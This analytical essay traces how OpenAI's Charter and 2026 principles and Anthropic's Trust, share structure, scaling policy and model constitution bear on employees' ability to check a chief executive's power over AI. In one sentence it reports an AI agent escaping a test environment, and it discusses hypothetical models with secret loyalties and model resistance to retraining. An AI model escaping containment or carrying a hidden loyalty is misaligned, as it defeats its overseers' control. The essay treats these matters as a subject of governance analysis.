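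Ebrahim makes a better argument about the restructuring. He points out that the missions of the Foundation and the PBC do not mention safety either, and concludes that it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Under the agreements with the two states, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Suppose a director wants to release a risky model early because it would help many people who are ill. He can argue that release would serve the mission, since those people are part of humanity. A colleague who disagreed could answer him better if the mission were to benefit humanity safely.

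### The 2026 principles and the Charter

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles without withdrawing its Charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman introduced them as "the principles that guide our work". The Charter opens by describing itself in very similar terms, but Altman did not mention it or explain how the two documents relate.

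| Subject | The Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" |
| Duty | OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and it will minimise conflicts of interest | No mention of a fiduciary duty or conflicts of interest |
| A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and start assisting | No mention |
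| Safety problems | OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe | OpenAI will keep working on safety, and expects periods when it must work with others on serious problems "before proceeding further" |
| Capabilities | OpenAI must be at the cutting edge | OpenAI will advance capabilities "carefully" and needs "huge amounts" of infrastructure |
| Publishing research | OpenAI publishes most of its research but expects to publish less | No mention |
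| Changes to the text | No procedure | OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change |

The new promise about power is broader than the old one in some respects. It omits the word "unduly", so a leader can't defend a particular concentration of power as a due one. It also isn't limited to "uses" of AI, so it could apply to someone who merely holds the only copy of a powerful model. Altman was more open than the Charter about where the danger lies. He warned of a future in which a "small handful of companies" controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wrote that AI labs should not make all the key decisions themselves. *Built for broad benefit* added in June that OpenAI did not want to see power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals", and the mention of individuals would be useful to the engineer,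 who is worried about one man.

In other respects the promise is weaker. The Charter's pledge covers OpenAI's own conduct, so the company breaks it by enabling a forbidden use. But OpenAI could try to resist the concentration of power and fail without breaking its promise. Altman also explained that the principle means giving everyone access to AI and making key decisions through democratic processes. OpenAI could therefore claim to be keeping the promise whenever it gains users, even if its chief executive had a private copy of a better model.

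The new wording slightly changes two of the three hypothetical cases. A model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive is still very hard to defend. The exclusive contract with a security service becomes easier to defend, because an elected government can present itself as the democratic process. But OpenAI would find it harder to justify keeping its strongest model to itself for six months, because Altman's stated goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He could answer that he also promised to err on the side of caution.

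The reference to democratic processes is of limited use to employees, because they can't show that a leader has bypassed a process that nobody has set up. In May 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems. It said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this but planned to experiment. Three years later, Altman's principles still didn't describe a mechanism.

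The principle is also in tension with OpenAI's size. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes that OpenAI has become one of the industry's most powerful companies, and suggests that political pressure and the prospect of regulation may explain its new interest in the subject. Altman defends buying so much computing power as a way to make AI cheap and widely available. That might be true, but a company that owned most of the computers would still set the terms for everyone else's use of them.

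OpenAI uses "commit" or "committed" five times in the Charter, including for the power pledge and the stop-and-assist clause. In the 2026 principles, "committed" appears only once, in a closing remark about making the future better than the past, and several of the main statements begin with "we believe". An employee can accuse a company of breaking a commitment, but if the company only stated a belief, it can say it has changed its mind. However, the statements on resisting concentrated power and on transparency both begin with "we will", which most readers would take as a promise.

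OpenAI now tends to cite the newer text. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* listed the five principles and described them as guiding "how we build AI", but did not mention the Charter. The Charter was still online, and a copy from June had no note about the newer principles. Someone who joined OpenAI that summer could easily have learned the five principles without hearing of the stop-and-assist clause. This makes the Charter less useful for coordination, though its wording is unchanged, because employees can no longer assume that new colleagues have read it.

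Unlike OpenAI, Google put a note on its 2018 principles directing readers to the latest version. OpenAI's approach is better for employees in one respect, because they can still cite the Charter as a current document, but they also have to persuade colleagues that it still applies.

### Stop-and-assist as rivals drew level

The 2026 principles keep little of the stop-and-assist clause. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they had sufficiently solved serious safety problems. This is a forecast, and it doesn't depend on a rival's progress. OpenAI would continue its own work afterwards rather than step aside. But it could have to wait even when it is ahead of everyone else, a case the old clause didn't cover.

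Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out the omission and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion that month, level with OpenAI's. The Charter's drafters wrote the clause for a time when a competitor might be ahead, though a valuation doesn't show who is closest to AGI. OpenAI's leaders seem never to have said publicly whether Anthropic, or any other company, met the clause's conditions.

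Their general remarks are mixed. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted OpenAI's view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. That view fits the worry behind the clause. But a month earlier, a source had told Axios that Greg Brockman was building a leadership team he hopes will "catapult OpenAI past Anthropic" in sales to businesses (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). A company can compete for customers and still stop racing to AGI, though the revenue from those customers pays for its next model.

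Altman came closest to discussing the clause at a staff meeting in October, where he described three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, lists them as an international regulator modelled on the atomic energy agency, a merger of the leading labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. Altman preferred the regulator and opposed the single company. He told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree.

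Huxiu reports that the merger was known as the "Demis plan". In 2017 OpenAI's founders had feared that Demis Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, so this suggests a company's view of its rivals can change a great deal. But a merger is quite different from stop-and-assist, because the other labs would have to consent to it and OpenAI would presumably keep a share of control. The stop-and-assist clause would require OpenAI to give up the race even if nobody else did, which is very close to what Altman told staff it could not do.

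These accounts of the meeting depend on two anonymous sources, and a chief executive may speak loosely to his staff. He could also argue that no rival qualifies under the clause, so OpenAI has nothing to give up yet. But his remarks would be better evidence than the text on the website for an employee who wanted to know whether the company would honour the clause.

### New meanings for "AGI" and "all of humanity"

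OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work, but OpenAI and its leaders have used the term in at least two other ways. In an older post, to which it added a note about its changed structure in October 2025, OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Altman has described AGI as equivalent to "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", according to Semafor's report on the new core values.

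Altman's version is much easier to meet. A system as good as an average colleague does not have to outperform anyone or be good at most kinds of work. Suppose a careful rival has a 70% chance of building such a system within two years, but only a 20% chance of building one that outperforms people at most jobs. The rival would meet the Charter's typical condition for stop-and-assist only under Altman's description, not under the Charter's own definition. OpenAI's leaders could also use the easier definition to avoid the clause, by announcing that OpenAI had already built AGI and so no rival could trigger it.

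Loose use of the term "AGI" can occasionally help staff. Until July 2026, Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, had the title "CEO of AGI deployment", according to Fortune's *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (2026). OpenAI's leaders might argue that the first half of the power pledge does not yet apply, because it concerns influence over "AGI's deployment". An employee could reply that the company had put an executive in charge of AGI deployment. The employee would be right to find the leaders' excuse odd, although a job title is weak evidence of what a text written eight years earlier means.

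By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking more about superintelligence. Altman kept AGI in the mission but didn't define it in the new principles, and his warning about a handful of companies concerned superintelligence. As attention moves from AGI to superintelligence, the commitments that OpenAI tied to AGI may seem out of date. The power pledge should seem less dated than the stop-and-assist commitment, because its second half covers "AI or AGI".

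OpenAI has changed the phrase "benefits all of humanity" less than the evidence it offers for that benefit. In its early tax returns, the company said it wanted the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In the 2026 principles, Altman mainly describes benefit as access to AI systems that people use to pursue their own goals and create value. This view is reasonable, and many people do get a lot from such systems, but it also makes OpenAI's commercial success look like progress on the mission, since nearly every new customer counts as someone who benefits. Access can spread widely while the profits and the important decisions stay with a few people, a problem that the earlier goal of distributing benefits "evenly" at least addressed.

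### The statement of 30 November 2026

Altman and Brockman gave power a different meaning in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

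The statement proposes requiring labs to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It does not propose where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if they didn't. An OpenAI employee therefore can't yet use it to show that a particular model exceeds the limit.

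Most of the statement concerns people losing control to machines, whereas the engineer fears that one person will use a machine to gain control over everyone else. If the chief executive has a private copy that obeys him perfectly, a person still controls it. Altman and Brockman also wanted to preserve "individual agency" and freedom, which such an executive might threaten, but they proposed no safeguard against him.

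Where they mentioned concentrated power directly, they treated competition as a protection, writing that it "helps prevent a concentration of power". In the Charter, OpenAI had presented competition mainly as a danger, because a race might leave too little time for safety. The two views are compatible, since several companies can check one another's power and still rush. But the newer view gives OpenAI a reason to ignore the stop-and-assist clause. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped Anthropic, there would be one fewer independent company at the frontier, and Anthropic would be more powerful.

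This conflict between the clause and the power pledge has been in the Charter since 2018. The drafters could have reduced it by requiring the project that received OpenAI's help to accept outside oversight. Competition between companies also does very little to limit power within them, since five rival companies could each have a chief executive with a private model.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI meant what it said about caution. In September, after an AI agent got out of a test environment, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin noted. It is hard to know how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and because it followed OpenAI's own accident, it is weak evidence that the company would stop for a rival.

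Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, probably described the engineer's problem better than anyone else at the company. In an essay that September, he wrote of the need to prevent an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. He also called for common safety standards and more cooperation between governments and companies, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*. Today, those thousands of experts can check a leader by refusing to help. None of OpenAI's official texts explains as clearly why that check might disappear, but Pachocki's essay does not bind the company.

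### The team that looked after the mission

Altman created the post of head of mission alignment in September 2024 and gave it to Joshua Achiam, on the day Mira Murati announced she was leaving. Achiam's job was to make sure OpenAI's "internal culture and operations" fitted its mission, according to Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI*. His small team also explained the mission to staff and the public, Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reported.

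An employee with doubts could have asked such a team whether a project was consistent with the Charter without having to accuse her manager of anything, and staff might have learned from its answers how OpenAI interpreted the text. It is unclear whether the team ever worked this way. Nobody seems to have reported a decision that it changed, and its known duties did not include a power to stop a project.

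In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. Achiam became "chief futurist", studying how AI would change the world. That work is useful but much further from checking the company's own conduct. His old job had given him some protection when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, and OpenAI appointed no successor who would have had the same protection.

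He left the company in August 2026, around the same time as the heads of ethics and safety systems, Axios reported. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

OpenAI could close teams like these without changing the Charter, but spreading a duty across many teams makes it harder to tell whether anyone is still performing it. After the Mission Alignment team closed, an employee who wanted an opinion on the power pledge would have had to ask her manager or write to a director. There is still a decent argument for closing such teams. If seven people are responsible for the mission, everyone else may feel free to ignore it, and specialists can do more good inside the groups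 that build the models.

### OpenAI's case for changing its principles

Altman defended change as a principle, writing that the only way to deal with a very unpredictable future was to be ready to update OpenAI's positions. He recalled that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The worry turned out to be misplaced, and the company learned to release models in stages and study what happened. OpenAI makes the same argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which treats safety as a science that has to learn from real use as well as theory.

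OpenAI feared harm from GPT-2 and changed its policy when that harm didn't arrive, which is a good reason to revise a prediction. The stop-and-assist clause also rests on the prediction that one careful project might pull ahead of the rest. If four companies are level, OpenAI could stop and help one while the other three kept racing. That would be a respectable reason to redraft the clause, perhaps as a promise to stop if the others did too, but Altman gave no reason when he left it out.

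Other commitments depend much less on predictions. The power pledge expresses a judgment that nobody should use AI to gain undue power. By releasing models, OpenAI can learn more about how people might gain such power, but it can't discover that such power is acceptable. That knowledge should have made the pledge more specific over time, for instance with a rule against hidden loyalties in models.

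OpenAI's record is mixed at best. When it found that its military ban might block useful cybersecurity work, it removed far more than it needed to fix the problem. It deleted "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" without saying what it had learned about financial returns. In these years it mostly replaced fairly specific wording with broad wording. A company that wanted more freedom to act would probably do this, but so might one that was honestly unsure about the future.

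The main exception is the promise to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. An employee could check this after any revision by looking for an announcement that gives a date, a list of changes and a reason. The document that contained the promise would have failed this test, because Altman did not say how it differed from the Charter and Desmarais had to work that out. Altman's promise was about future changes, so OpenAI had not yet broken it. But he did not specify whether "operating principles" includes the Charter, and staff would do well to ask him before anyone proposes to edit the power pledge.

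## Anthropic's public benefit commitments, 2021 to 2026

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Jack Clark, had presented OpenAI's Charter to Congress three years earlier. The founders put a short statement of purpose in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation instead of writing their own charter. They later created a trust to choose most of the company's directors, and left more exact promises to policies that management could revise.

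### The purpose and the Trust

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation includes a commitment to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. When it announced a new trustee, Anthropic described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". The transition might be safer if Anthropic stopped building AI, so an employee who wanted it to stop could cite the second wording. She would struggle to cite the first, because it presupposes that Anthropic will build advanced AI. Only the first has legal force, however. Neither wording mentions power, so an engineer who objected to giving the chief executive a private copy of the model would have to argue, presumably against the chief executive's own view, that this is not responsible development.

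The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic's directors to the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic created it during a funding round in 2023, with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. They elect directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which gives them no share of the profits. Their power grew in stages, and since February 2026 they have been entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

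For much of 2026, the Trust did not use its power to choose a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a director chosen by the Trust resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have ended the even split by filling the seat.

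The trustees' independence is also open to question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. This doesn't show that he acted improperly as a trustee, but trustees who might want such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

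The engineer could write to the trustees, but the trustees could do little beyond choosing different directors and giving advice. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic has denied them any authority over daily management or strategy. They are entitled to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, as loops found. Copying a model within the company might not count as a transfer.

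### How the Trust's power can change

From the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This is defensible because nobody had tried such a trust before and the trustees might have turned out to be incompetent. But AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but also noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

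Staff could not easily judge how serious this risk was. In the certificate, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by 7 October 2026, less than three weeks before it filed to sell shares to the public.

The share offering in November changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the offering, describes five classes of common stock:

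| Class | Held by | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The Trust | Election of a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

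The founders' votes let them elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, and their voting share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days.

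Before the offering, critics worried mostly that investors would overrule the Trust. Large investors such as Amazon now have no general vote, so the founders are a more likely source of pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if employees supported them. This voting structure protects the company's purpose well against an investor who wants higher profits, but much less against a founder who wants more power.

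Anthropic also planned for the Trust losing its Class T stock. If the stock passed to someone with no duty to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. However, the new holder would choose the directors who interpret the public benefit purpose.

### A vote for employees

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has given employees a formal vote on who governs the company. The vote applies to one "designated" seat among the Trust's four. If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

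The founders elect three directors, and the Trust can choose three others without anyone's approval. The seventh seat could therefore determine who controls the board. If the founders and the Trust disagreed about who should fill it, employees could decide.

The vote is a check on the Trust, not on the executives. The engineer can't call one, and the committee that can includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The committee would presumably call a vote only when it expected staff to side with it. That expectation might well be right, since OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive against the board in 2023.

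The vote could still sometimes help staff. Suppose the Trust wanted to replace a designated director who had approved the chief executive's private model. Employees who knew about the model could tell their colleagues before the vote, and the result would show how many agreed with them. They could also give the trustees evidence. If it proved misconduct by the director, the Trust could remove the director without the employees' approval.

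### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its most specific promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections that a model needed at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

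Employees could have checked this promise more easily than the pledge in OpenAI's Charter, because it is clear whether a company has stopped training a model. Anthropic's leaders still judged whether the protections were adequate, but they had to do so against requirements they had already published.

From October 2024, the policy also provided for staff to report suspected breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer, with protection against retaliation. Reports about the officer's conduct could go to the board. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, a few months after OpenAI's exit agreements had caused a scandal.

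That is a better channel than most of the staff in this history had, but it has two weaknesses for someone worried about a founder. The officer in October 2024 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who now shares control of the founders' vote. The channel also dealt with breaches of a policy about dangerous models. The engineer could have used it if the private copy bypassed security controls the policy required, but not merely because the copy gave one person too much power.

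Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, or to delay releasing them, when they outpaced its safety measures. According to Time, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

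This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, which applies when a rival is ahead. If two companies are level, each can say its condition has not been met. An Anthropic employee who wanted a pause would also have to argue about her company's position in the race, which executives know far more about than she does.

Anthropic gave competition and weak regulation as its main reasons. One executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. But the company had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when rivals were close. Employees who had relied on the promise learned that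 Anthropic would keep it only until doing so became difficult.

In exchange, Anthropic offered more information through its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which provides for regular risk reports, external review of those reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Staff can use a risk report to argue that a model is dangerous, but the report does not oblige anyone to stop training it.

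Anthropic announced the revised text and published copies with the changes marked for the three further versions it issued between April and May. Google, by contrast, had left journalists to discover what it deleted from its AI Principles. Anthropic employees can show exactly which words changed and when, although they have no say in the next revision.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. Anthropic's staff did not publicly revolt, and Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the policy, defended the change. The best-known resignation that month came two weeks before the change. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, wrote in his resignation letter that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".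 He included himself in that criticism and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise, so his letter is evidence of unease about the company's values but not of a reaction to the new policy.

Staff may have stayed quiet because they found the reasons convincing, because they thought objecting was pointless, or because they were reluctant to damage a company whose shares they would soon be able to sell.

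### A constitution written for a model

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution addressed to its AI model, Claude, describing the values and character the company tries to give the model through training. The constitution says more about concentrated power than any other Anthropic text. It notes that people who seized power in the past needed "many human hands", including those of soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse. Because AI could make their help unnecessary, the constitution calls for Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

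Anthropic also suggested judging whether power is legitimate by asking whether people are gaining it through a process widely seen as fair, whether it remains subject to checks and can later be undone, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI gave no comparable guidance on the meaning of "unduly".

These questions work quite well in the engineer's case. The chief executive bypassed a procedure that applies to everyone else. Without logs, nobody can check what he does with the model, and if he has also asked her to keep quiet, he fails on openness too. A model trained to be secretly loyal to him would fail on all three counts. The questions are less decisive about an exclusive contract with a government's security service, but they do raise the issue of whether courts and legislators can still restrain the agency.

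An employee who cited the constitution against her leaders would have a good argument from consistency. Anthropic compares Claude's refusal with an employee's, so a manager could hardly argue that it is wrong for the model to help with a request but fine for an engineer to do so. Many of her colleagues are also likely to know the text, because they train models on it or test whether models follow it.

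Her manager could answer that the constitution describes how Claude should behave and contains no promises about how executives will. Anthropic can rewrite it and has said that it expects to. Its strictest prohibition concerns extreme attempts to seize control of a society, its military or its economy, and a private copy of a model falls far short of that. The constitution also covers only the publicly available mainline Claude models. Anthropic said that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a chief executive who wanted an obedient model could ask for one of those.

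The constitution has an unusual kind of enforcement, because the model itself might refuse an order. But Claude's values come from training, and people at Anthropic control the training. The constitution tells Claude to withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that someone at the company is training it without authorisation, but not to use deception or sabotage to resist retraining. If an executive ordered a secret change to Claude's values, the employees asked to make it would be in a better position than Claude to stop it. For them, the constitution would be useful mainly as a record of what the company had said the model should be, which they could compare with the new training data.

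### The dispute with the Pentagon

The largest staff response to any of Anthropic's commitments came from employees of other companies. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate it a supply chain risk.

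OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening. Sam Altman said the agreement respected similar limits, but it also allowed all lawful uses, and critics doubted that the limits added much to existing law. After several days of criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance. Altman conceded that the company's haste had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

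Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had by then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy would work only if staff at each company didn't know where the others stood. In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, submitted a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics work at OpenAI, resigned that month, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

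These employees rallied around the two limits rather than a founding text. OpenAI's staff could have argued that mass surveillance "unduly" concentrates power in a government, one of the more natural uses of the Charter's pledge. Instead, the letter relied on restrictions a competitor had set for its military customers. That made sense for signers from two companies, since Google's staff had no reason to care about OpenAI's Charter, and Google had deleted its own list of forbidden uses a year earlier.

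The wording of the limits probably also helped. People who disagree about how much power a government should have can still agree that a machine should not decide by itself to kill someone. Signers could understand what they were opposing without knowing much about the contract. This fits the experiments in which specific rules influenced people more than general ones.

The dispute was also unusually easy to organise around because staff had a deadline, an example of a company that had refused and a government as their main opponent. The engineer's opponent, by contrast, is her own chief executive, and her colleagues may not know that anything has happened. Dean's name on a legal brief also gave junior employees some cover, which they would lack if they accused someone at his level.

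Because Anthropic's limits were specific, its objection to domestic surveillance did not cover the surveillance of foreigners, and its objection to fully autonomous weapons allowed many other military uses. An employee who thought no government should watch a whole population would have found the Charter's broader language closer to her view.

The campaign had mixed results. OpenAI kept its contract but improved the terms, and Google accepted classified work in April despite another staff letter. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Staff had agreed on a limit within days, but only Anthropic, whose leaders had already chosen that limit, held to it.

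### Public shareholders and the purpose

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In its share filing, the company had described its position on the race to build more powerful AI. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic believed it would lose to its rivals if it did not automate AI research, and that slowing down would work only if the whole industry did.

Two employees could accept this account of the race and still disagree about the purpose clause. One might think responsible development means being as careful as competition allows, and the other that a responsible company would refuse to race at all. The only word in the clause that addresses this is "responsibly", and the directors decide what it means unless a court finds their judgment unreasonable.

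Public shareholders can't vote for a different interpretation. Anthropic warned them in the filing that they would generally not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg reported. They can still influence the company through the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the duty to balance profit against public benefit. A low price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the wealth of its staff, who might then be less supportive of a costly safety decision.

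By Zinner's account, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, and nearly all of its long-term commitments are for computing. The suppliers' shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them rights if the company fails to pay. A director who proposed a long pause would have to explain how Anthropic would make those payments without the revenue from its next model, and the founders' majority would not help with that.

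Going public may have given staff slightly more power to enforce Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Shareholders can sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation if they own at least $2 million of its stock, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. Some early employees probably own that many. But courts usually defer to directors, and an investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can bring the same kind of claim.

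With a public market, employees also depend less on their leaders for permission to sell shares than OpenAI's staff did in 2023. An Anthropic employee can sell vested shares on the exchange once any restrictions from the offering expire. She therefore has less to lose if a refusal fails, though she could still lose her job and her unvested shares.

Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it logged all access to its strongest models, and the engineer knew that the chief executive had exempted himself. She could report the statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as misleading without proving that his conduct was irresponsible or that his power was undue.
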